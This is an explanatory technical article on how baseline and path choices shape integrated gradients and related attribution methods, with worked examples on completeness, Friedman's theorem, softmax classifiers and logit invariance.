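# Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients and other path attribution methods

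## Path attribution and why it needs a baseline

Path attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, which training tunes until the function turns inputs (the pixels of a photograph, say) into useful outputs (the name of the object in it). An attribution is a number for each input feature that measures how much the feature contributed to the output. To compute these numbers, a path attribution method starts from a second input, the baseline, and accumulates the network's gradients along a path from there to the input being explained. The best-known method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) set out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It is still widely used. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes it as a gold standard and lists dependence on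 the baseline as its most notable practical limitation.

### One photograph and one score

The attribution problem is easiest to see with an image classifier. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan mostly worked with an Inception network trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. Its output is a score for each of 1,000 classes. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog that accompanies their paper, uses a photograph of a fireboat as its example. The network's score for "fireboat" is 0.999961. The attribution problem is to determine how much each of the 150,528 numbers contributed to that score.

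"Score" can mean two things here. The last layer of a classifier first computes one unrestricted number per class, the logit, which may be negative and has no fixed scale. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Every $p_c$ is positive and together they sum to one. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each probability depends on all the logits, so the probability of "fireboat" can go up just because the logits of other classes went down. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they generated images typical of a class. The 0.999961 above is a softmax probability. Explanations of the probability and the logit can differ because the two are different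 functions.

### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

Attribution is easy for a linear model. If the output is $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, then feature $i$ contributes its coefficient times its value, $w_ix_i$, and the constant $b$ is left over. A deep network has no single coefficient for each pixel, but it does have a gradient, a list of slopes with one for each input number. The slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output $f$ changes when $x_i$ alone changes slightly. In a linear model, the slopes are the coefficients. Simonyan and colleagues therefore approximated the network near a given image by a linear function with the same slopes. They ranked the pixels by the size of their slopes, since a small change to a pixel with a large slope changes the output a lot.

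The weakness is that slopes describe the network's behavior only near a given image. For the fireboat photograph, the blog post multiplies each slope by its pixel value, as one would for a linear model. The products add up to $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, while the score is almost 1, and the pixels that stand out lie below a bridge, far from the boat. Scaling all pixel values by a factor $\alpha$, from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the full photograph), shows why. The score jumps while the image is still very dark and hardly changes once $\alpha$ passes 0.2. At full brightness the score has levelled off, so the slopes are tiny and carry little information about how it got so high. This is usually called saturation.

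Pixels with large gradients can look irrelevant to a person and also be unnecessary to the network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, the precursor of the 2017 paper, tested this on a photograph of a reflex camera. The largest gradients fell to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score for "reflex camera" from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the network did not need them. They also repeated the dimming experiment on thirty random ImageNet images. The score flattened on all of them, for most as early as $\alpha = 0.2$. Softmax keeps its output below 1, which would cause some flattening by itself, but the logits flattened too. Thirty images and one architecture are not a large sample, but even a function of one variable can produce the same failure.

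### The one-variable example

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is one of the commonest building blocks of neural networks: it leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The 2017 paper uses a network with a single ReLU and a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and is flat at 1 from there on. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, $f(0) = 0$ and $f(2) = 1$. Since $x$ is the only feature, the whole rise must be due to it. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and attributes nothing to $x$. Multiplying the gradient by the input value doesn't help, since $2 \times 0 = 0$.

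Sundararajan and colleagues turned this failure into a requirement, which they call Sensitivity(a). If the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature, and the network's outputs for them differ, then that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. (A companion requirement, Sensitivity(b), is that a feature on which the function does not depend at all must receive zero. Gradients meet that one.)

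### Integrated gradients

The remedy is to collect slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input, including the part where the output is still moving. Write $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline. Integrated gradients attributes to feature $i$ the amount

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The first factor is how far feature $i$ has moved from its baseline value. The second is the integral, which averages the gradient with respect to feature $i$ along the straight line from baseline to input. The point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ traces this line as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains that the first factor comes from the chain rule. A small step $d\alpha$ along the line changes feature $i$ by $(x_i - x'_i)\,d\alpha$, and multiplying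 this change by the gradient gives the change in output due to that feature.

In the one-variable network, the input differs from the baseline by $2 - 0 = 2$, and the points on the line between them are $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line, where $2\alpha < 1$, and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. The attribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which equals the rise in the output.

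Nobody can do the integral by hand for a real network, so a program approximates it by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough. The approximation can be poor with few points. In the one-variable network, ten points (0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2) give 0.8 instead of 1, and a hundred points give 0.98.

The baseline of 0 was a choice, and other choices lead to other answers for the same network and the same input of 2:

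| Baseline $x'$ | Output at the baseline | Difference from baseline | Average gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All of these rows are correct. Each attribution equals the change in output between that row's baseline and the input, and the output does not change between 1.5 and 2. The last row also shows the problem with the plain gradient. Unofficial Google Data Science describes the gradient as a method whose baseline is a slight perturbation of the input, and so too close to it. Here both points lie on the plateau, where the output is the same.

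### The path is a separate choice

A straight line is not the only way to get from one point to another. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any reasonably smooth path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The path method for $\gamma$ attributes to feature $i$

$$A^{\gamma}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Each feature $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$ along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Moving this constant outside the integral gives the formula for integrated gradients.

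With one feature and fixed endpoints, the path does not affect the attribution, but with two features it can. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. The straight path from the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2. A path from the same baseline that raises $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$ gives the attribution (0, 1), because the output stays at 0 while $x_1$ rises and increases only while $x_2$ rises. Sarpong and Commey also compute the attribution for a straight path from the baseline (1, 0). The result is again (0, 1), this time because $x_1$ is the same at both ends.

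Theibaseline and the path both affect the attributions, and researchers have varied both. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several alternatives to the straight line. At each step, Guided Integrated Gradients changes the features whose gradients are currently small, to avoid regions where the gradients are noisy. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Because deblurring has to start from a blurred image, choosing this path also means choosing a blurred baseline.

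The arguments for the straight line are that it is the simplest path and that it treats interchangeable features alike. The corner path doesn't treat them alike, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles in $x_1x_2$ but one of them gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy a short list of axioms, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) found the first claim false as stated and repaired it with an additional axiom. On the second, they cite Lerma and Lucas (2021), who noted that other, less simple single-path methods also satisfy all the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues also narrowed the link to Sensitivity(a). It holds for the straight line and for any other path along which no feature reverses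 direction, but a path with reversals can attribute part of the change to a feature whose value is the same at both ends. These corrections weaken the claim that integrated gradients is the only possible method, but they don't change the formula. They also don't help in choosing a baseline, because the axioms hold for every baseline.

### Why compare with anything at all

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by appealing to how people assign blame. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline input represents the absence of the cause. They note in their blog post that even multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value in a linear model implicitly makes this comparison, using an input with no features, where every $x_i$ is 0, as the baseline.

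The idea of a baseline was not new in 2017, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. The attribution method DeepLIFT already had a "reference input" in its first version, which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) presented in *Not Just a Black Box*. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on the reference input, and passes the differences back to the features layer by layer. In their toy network, two inputs both equal −1 and the output is 0.1, but both gradients are zero because a ReLU is switched off. On the reference input, where both are 0, the output is 0.5. DeepLIFT attributes one third of the −0.4 difference to the first input and two thirds to the second. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) advises choosing the reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences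 against?" Sundararajan and colleagues also used a baseline, but objected that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, and they showed an example. Integrated gradients depends only on the function, so it gives both networks the same scores.

We usually judge whether a cause mattered by imagining it removed and everything else unchanged. This test fails on an example from the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, a network that outputs the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both look irrelevant. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) attributes 1/2 to each, because it starts with both absent and increases them together. The method therefore compares the input with one that represents the absence of everything at once, and someone has to specify that baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific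 Regression* (2026) counts this as a possible advantage, since an explicit baseline makes clear which question the explanation answers.

Integrated gradients is the same calculation as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, the economics method it comes from, which divides the cost of a project among the people whose demands it serves. In cost sharing, nobody has to choose a baseline, because it is always zero demand, which has zero cost. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that neither fact carries over to neural networks, where the baseline need not be the zero vector and the output there can be anything. Anyone choosing a baseline for a network therefore has to consider both what state of the features it represents and what output the network gives there, and settling one does not settle the other. In the example of $x_1x_2$, the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) both have an output of 0, but the straight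 line from the first splits the credit evenly, while the line from the second gives it all to $x_2$.

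## Completeness: what the attributions add up to

In the one-variable network, the attribution equalled the change in output for every baseline in the table. The same holds for the sum of the attributions when there are many features. The name for this property is completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. If the output at the baseline is near zero, the total is roughly $f(x)$. Averaging the attributions over several baselines replaces $f(x')$ in this total with the average output at those baselines.

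### The proof and its small print

Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the straight line, so that $g(0) = f(x')$ and $g(1) = f(x)$. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$. The integral of the $i$-th term on the right is $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$, which completes the proof. The same proof works for a curved path, with $d\gamma_i/d\alpha$ in place of $x_i - x'_i$, so every path method is complete.

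The proof needs a gradient along the path, but a network with ReLUs has kinks where the gradient doesn't exist. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that completeness can fail if $f$ is only continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, which is what Sundararajan and colleagues assumed. For example, Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero at almost every point, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under stronger conditions. There must be a limit on how steep $f$ can get between any two points, which is true of common networks, and the path must not run along a kink.

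The gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ doesn't exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are equal at every point. Software still returns attributions for this path, but they depend on how the maximum is coded. If a program computes it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, as is usual, $x_2$ gets the entire attribution. If it uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ instead, $x_1$ does. The total is 1 in both cases. Such ties are rare in real inputs, but a zero baseline and two equal features are enough to produce one here.

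### Why anyone wanted it

Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", and note that work on earlier methods, including DeepLIFT, had already identified it as desirable. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the network's score as a number and don't just pick the top label. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums from people's credit features. With completeness, a customer whose premium is 200 dollars above the baseline premium can see how much of the difference comes from each feature, which a ranking of the features would not show.

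Completeness therefore puts attributions in the same unit as the model's output. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) describe the size of an attribution as the amount the feature contributed to the change in output, and the sign as the direction. The 2017 paper uses this property on a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. These are percentages of the score itself only if the baseline's score is close to zero. Otherwise they are percentages of the difference between the molecule's score and the baseline's.

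*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness intuitive but overly restrictive, and keeps only linearity from the usual axioms. It also proves that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. To illustrate, suppose a network outputs 5 for every input. No feature has any effect, so each should get an attribution of 0, but without a baseline the attributions would have to add up to 5. With a baseline, they have to add up to $5 - 5 = 0$.

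Completeness is also a weak requirement on its own. For the fireboat photograph, it is one equation in 150,528 unknowns. A method that attributed the entire change in score to the top left pixel would satisfy it.

### The same product from six baselines

For the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), many different attributions satisfy the equation. The slope of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the attribution to $x_1$ is the integral of $x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ along the path. Lerma and Lucas draw this as an area. With $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis, $x_1$ gets the area under the path and $x_2$ gets the area between the path and the vertical axis. If the path starts at (0, 0) and neither feature ever decreases along it, the two areas make up the unit square, so the attributions always sum to 1. A path that curves below the diagonal gives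 less to $x_1$ and more to $x_2$ than the straight path does.

The picture also works for other baselines. Under a straight line from $(a, b)$ to (1, 1) lies a trapezium of width $1 - a$ and average height $(1 + b)/2$. The attributions are therefore

$$A_1 = \frac{(1-a)(1+b)}{2}, \qquad A_2 = \frac{(1-b)(1+a)}{2}$$

and they add up to $1 - ab$, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

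| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| (0.25, 1) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Completeness holds in every row, so it is no reason to prefer one of these baselines to another. The output at the baseline determines the total, which is 1 if that output is 0 and 0.75 if it is 0.25. How the features share the total also depends on where the baseline is, even among baselines with the same output. The output is 0 at every baseline on the line segments from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but together these baselines produce every possible division of 1 into two non-negative parts.

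### Friedman's theorem

According to a proposition in the 2017 paper, path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness together with three other axioms. Sensitivity(b) requires zero attribution for a feature that never affects the output. Linearity requires that if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. The paper does not prove the proposition itself but relies on a theorem about dividing costs from Friedman (2004), *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*.

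Friedman's setting is narrower than it looks. Lundstrom and colleagues list its conditions: the baseline is zero demand, the cost is a smooth function that never falls when someone demands more, and nobody's share of the cost may be negative. Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) exactly when it is a weighted average of path methods with monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction. The average may run over infinitely many paths, as the abstract of an earlier working paper by Friedman makes clear.

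The averages matter because they include methods that differ from integrated gradients, such as Shapley–Shubik. This method raises the features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, and averages the attributions over all possible orders. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients gives it the whole change of 1. Shapley–Shubik gives each feature 1/2, because the whole change happens when the second feature is raised, and each feature is second in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to Shapley–Shubik is the amount of computation, since an image with 10,000 pixels has 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 calls to the network.

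The more serious problem is that a network's output can fall as well as rise, so banning negative attributions makes no sense for networks in general. Without the ban, paths with reversals also satisfy all the axioms. For $x_1x_2$, consider a path that starts at (0, 0), goes around the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). It attributes −1 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, which add up to the change in output, 1. But within the square, raising $x_1$ never lowers the output, so no monotone path or average of monotone paths can give $x_1$ a negative attribution. The proposition is therefore false if "path methods" has the same meaning as in Friedman's theorem.

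Lundstrom and colleagues fixed it by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, then no attribution may be negative. This rules out the loop. With this axiom added, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) on smooth networks are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The main step in the proof is to add a linear function steep enough to make the network's output non-decreasing, apply Friedman's theorem to the sum, and use linearity to subtract the attributions of the added function. They extended the result to networks with ReLUs, again on the condition that the paths don't run along kinks. They left open whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average over paths of some kind, if paths that reverse direction are allowed.

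The corrected theorem still allows many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found several sets of further axioms that single out the straight line. One set requires a monotone path method to give the same attributions after a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and to treat interchangeable features alike. The first requirement forces all paths to be stretched copies of a single path, and the second makes that path straight. They still think it unlikely that any one attribution method is best for every purpose.

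All these results take the baseline as given, so the added axioms don't help in choosing one either. Even the axiom about units only requires converting the baseline along with the input. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want studies to report the baseline as one of them.

### Checking the sum

Completeness also has a practical use. A program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

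$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The exact attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which takes two runs of the network to compute. If the approximate attributions add up to something else, the sum used to approximate the integral is too coarse and needs more steps. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) contains a short proof that the gap equals the error in numerically integrating $g'$, the slope of the output along the line.

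Sundararajan and colleagues recommended this check in 2017. Their usual 20 to 300 steps brought the total within 5% of the change in output, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. These step counts don't guarantee a gap that small. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the gap for an Inception network on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs. It was 71% of the change in output with 16 steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128. The gradients change fastest when the image is at about a tenth of its full brightness, and few evenly spaced points fall there. Choosing the points better cut the gap at 16 steps from 71% to 40%.

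The completeness gap can be much larger for curved paths. For Guided Integrated Gradients, which picks its path as it goes, Swain and Singhi measured a gap of 61% even with 128 steps. The theorem guarantees completeness for the exact integral along a path, but a program's approximation may be far from that integral.

Methods outside the path family can also have a gap that more steps won't remove. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) combines path integrals with averages over subsets of features. Fanale calculates that in the basic version, the attributions for a pure product of $d$ features add up to only $1/d$ of its true value. For $x_1x_2$ and the baseline (0, 0), the total would be 1/2 instead of 1.

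A small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy than a large gap is of error, because errors in different features can cancel. Swain and Singhi note that the gap is only a lower bound on the true error. Take $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The correct attributions are 1, −1 and 1. A sum with a single step gives 2, −2 and 1. Both sets add up to 1, so the gap is zero even though two of the three attributions are twice their correct values.

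A better test is whether the individual attributions stop changing as the number of steps grows. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports both tests for a method that divides the change in output among pathways through a network. The gap in the total was below 1% with as few as 8 steps. At 64 steps, the separate contributions differed from their 512-step values by at most a hundredth of a typical contribution. The right number of steps can also depend on the baseline, since each baseline gives a different line to integrate along. *XU-RS*, a 2026 study of language models, lists 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

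The completeness check does not test whether the baseline is a good choice. For $x_1x_2$ and the baseline (0, 1), the output rises at a constant rate along the line to the input, so one step gives the exact answer. From (0, 0) the rate keeps growing, and it takes 20 steps to bring the total within 5%. The second integral is harder to approximate, but that has no bearing on which baseline is more sensible. If anything, the check favours baselines that are too close to the input, because the gradient tends to change less along a short line. In the one-variable network, the baseline of 1.5 lies on the same plateau as the input, and the check passes exactly with a single step.

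## Near-zero output and why it suits softmax classifiers

Completeness says that the attributions add up to a difference, but people usually want to explain the score itself. The most common advice on baselines comes from trying to close that gap. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that the difference is practically the score if the output at the baseline is about zero. In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues turned this into a recommendation that developers check their baseline for a near-zero score. The argument has four steps:

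1. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
2. For most deep networks, it is possible to find a baseline where $f(x') \approx 0$.
3. With such a baseline, the attributions add up to about $f(x)$.
4. The attributions therefore divide the output among the input features, and nobody has to mention the baseline when reading them.

The error in the third step is exactly $f(x')$, so how close to zero it needs to be depends on the size of the score being explained. Two examples in the 2016 paper come from a language model that predicts the next word, with the vectors for the preceding words set to zero as the baseline. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307, and the attributions added up to 0.5322. In another sentence, the model gave the word "ual" a probability of 0.0062, and the attributions added up to 0.0063. A baseline output of 0.003 would be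 less than 1% of the score for "than" but about half the score for "ual".

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. The total no longer depends on the baseline, but how it is split among the features still depends on where the path starts. In the $x_1x_2$ example, several baselines had an output of exactly zero but gave different attributions. "Divide" is also imprecise, because in the first sentence "more" got an attribution of 0.66, which is larger than the whole score, while "the" and "shareholders" got −0.18 and −0.14.

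### Why a thousand classes help

The 2017 paper defines a network as a function with outputs between 0 and 1, and its main example is a softmax classifier with 1,000 classes. Both facts support the case for a baseline with near-zero output. A probability cannot be below zero, so a near-zero output means that the network all but rules out the class. Since the class probabilities sum to one, a network that has no information and favours no class gives each of its $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$, which is 0.001 for 1,000 classes, 0.1 for ten and 0.5 for two.

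A real network need not give equal probabilities on an uninformative input, but with 1,000 classes, it can't give many of them a probability far from zero. At most nine classes can have a probability of 0.1 or more on any one input, because ten would leave nothing for the other 990. Almost any baseline therefore meets the near-zero condition for almost any class, so the condition is a weak test of a baseline.

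The exceptions are classes to which the network assigns a relatively high probability even without evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues tested their language model on 20 passages, scaling the vectors of ten preceding words up from zero. The probability of the next word started near zero in all but one passage, where the word to be predicted was the placeholder for everything outside the model's vocabulary. Rare words are common as a group, which is presumably why the placeholder's probability did not start near zero.

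### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two input features. The logit of class 1 is $10x_1 + 5x_2$, and the logits of all other classes are 0. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). On the straight line between them, the logit of class 1 is $15\alpha$, so the probability of class 1 is

$$p(\alpha) = \frac{e^{15\alpha}}{e^{15\alpha} + K - 1}$$

The probability $p$ starts at $1/K$ and ends very close to 1. Its slope is $10\,p(1-p)$ with respect to $x_1$ and $5\,p(1-p)$ with respect to $x_2$.

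*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) derives a general formula for this situation, where all logits grow in proportion from zero. It applies the formula to attention weights, which are also produced by softmax and measure how much a language model draws on each earlier word. At each point on the path, a feature's credit is calculated by taking how much it raises the logit of interest, subtracting the probability-weighted average of how much it raises all logits, and multiplying the difference by the probability of interest. In the example, $x_1$ raises the logit of class 1 at a rate of 10 and does not affect the others. The weighted average is $10p$, so the difference is $10(1-p)$, and multiplying by $p$ gives the slope above.

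Integrating the slopes gives these attributions:

| Classes | Probability at the baseline | Probability at the input | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The first feature always gets twice as much attribution as the second, because its effect on the logit is twice as large everywhere on the line. The number of classes changes the total attribution but not this ratio. With 1,000 classes, the first feature accounts for about two thirds of the probability. With two classes, the two features together account for only half of it, because the network gave class 1 a probability of 0.5 before either feature had any effect. The attributions are still correct, but they explain only the rise from 0.5 to 1.

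### Two classes cannot both start at zero

In the two-class version, a baseline with near-zero output has to be somewhere other than (0, 0). At (−1, 0), for example, the logit of class 1 is −10 and its probability is about 0.00005. The attributions for the input (1, 1) then add up to almost exactly 1, as intended, but they are 0.8 and 0.2. The first feature now differs from its baseline value by 2, while the second still differs by only 1, so the first gets four times as much attribution as the second instead of twice as much.

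The baseline (−1, 0) causes a bigger problem for inputs of class 2, because the probability of class 2 is already 0.99995 there. For the input (−1, −1), which the network assigns to class 2 with near certainty, the attributions for class 2 add up to less than 0.00005, all assigned to $x_2$. The first feature gets exactly zero because it has the same value at the baseline, although it contributes more than the second to the class 2 prediction. From the baseline (0, 0), the attributions for class 2 are 0.33 and 0.17, which reflects the features' effects on the logit.

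Binary classification always has this asymmetry, because a baseline with output near zero for one class has output near one for the other. Using a different near-zero baseline for each class would avoid the tiny totals, but the explanations of the two classes would then be relative to different baselines. With 1,000 classes, a single baseline can have output near zero for every class.

*WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for testing attribution methods on molecular graphs, uses a baseline of zeros and justifies this choice by saying that all 14 of its networks predict "no pattern" for that input. This baseline works well for explaining why a network found a pattern, but poorly for explaining why it found none, because in that case the output barely changes between the baseline and the input.

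### A logit of zero means nothing by itself

Many people apply integrated gradients to logits instead of probabilities. The near-zero argument doesn't carry over, because softmax ignores anything added to all logits at once. If every logit goes up by $t$, then

$$\frac{e^{z_c + t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + t}} = \frac{e^t e^{z_c}}{e^t \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_c$$

Adding 3 to every logit of the example changes the class-1 logit at the baseline from 0 to 3. The network then fails a near-zero check on the logit, but its probabilities and logit attributions do not change. Passing the check is just as uninformative, because a class with a logit of 0 has a probability near 1 if all other logits are −20 and near 0 if they are 20.

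The amount $t$ may also depend on the input, and then it changes the attributions. In the example, the attributions for the class-1 logit are 10 and 5. Adding $7x_2$ to every logit changes no probability for any input, but the class-1 logit becomes $10x_1 + 12x_2$ and its attributions become 10 and 12. The second feature is now the more important one. Both versions have a logit of 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so both satisfy the near-zero condition.

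Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) note in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit changes the logits' gradients arbitrarily but leaves the training loss unchanged. They conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, added the same term to all the logits of VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The term was ten times the summed activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer. The modified network gives the same probabilities as the original. They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a method that weights the activations of a late layer by gradients. For the modified network, the logit heatmaps for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all concentrated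 on the top left corner, while the probability heatmaps did not change. Integrated gradients has the same weakness because, by linearity, its attributions for the new logit are the old ones plus those for the added term.

Lerma and Lucas think this could conceivably happen without an attacker, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term and further training therefore can't remove it. The same fact also limits how large the term is likely to become. In an ordinary last layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the activations below it, and plain gradient descent never changes the average of the classes' weights from its random starting value. An average of 1,000 random numbers centred on zero is small, so a classifier with 1,000 classes should have only a small added term by default, though with two classes the average need not be small.

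### Centred logits and logit differences

The simplest fix is to subtract the average of all logits from the one being explained. Anything added to every logit is also added to the average, so it cancels. For DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues proposed subtracting each feature's mean contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class. Integrated gradients is linear in the function being explained, so this gives the same attributions as explaining the centred logit. In the example, the attributions are 10 and 5 multiplied by $1 - 1/K$, with or without the extra $7x_2$. They are 9.99 and 4.995 for 1,000 classes, and 5 and 2.5 for two.

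If a class has a centred logit of zero, its probability is at most $1/K$, because the average of the exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average. The probability equals $1/K$ when all logits are the same, and it can be far lower if a few other classes have very high logits.

Another repair is to explain the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

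$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

Again, a shared term cancels, so the attributions in the example are 10 and 5 for any number of classes. An output of zero now means that the network gives the two classes equal probability. However, somebody has to choose the second class. In one of their experiments with handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues chose it to match their goal of turning an image of an 8 into a 3. They took each pixel's score for 8 minus its score for 3 and erased up to 157 of the pixels with the largest difference, a fifth of the image. Then they measured how far the log-odds had moved towards 3.

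Binary classifiers with a single output already work like this. They turn one logit $z$ into the probability $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which is what softmax gives for two classes when the second logit is fixed at 0. Because the second logit can't shift, a logit of zero always means a probability of 0.5. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) computes integrated gradients on the logit of such a classifier, so it avoids the shared-term problem. But at a baseline with a near-zero logit, the classifier gives both classes about equal probability, whereas at a baseline with a near-zero probability, it gives the other class a probability close to 1.

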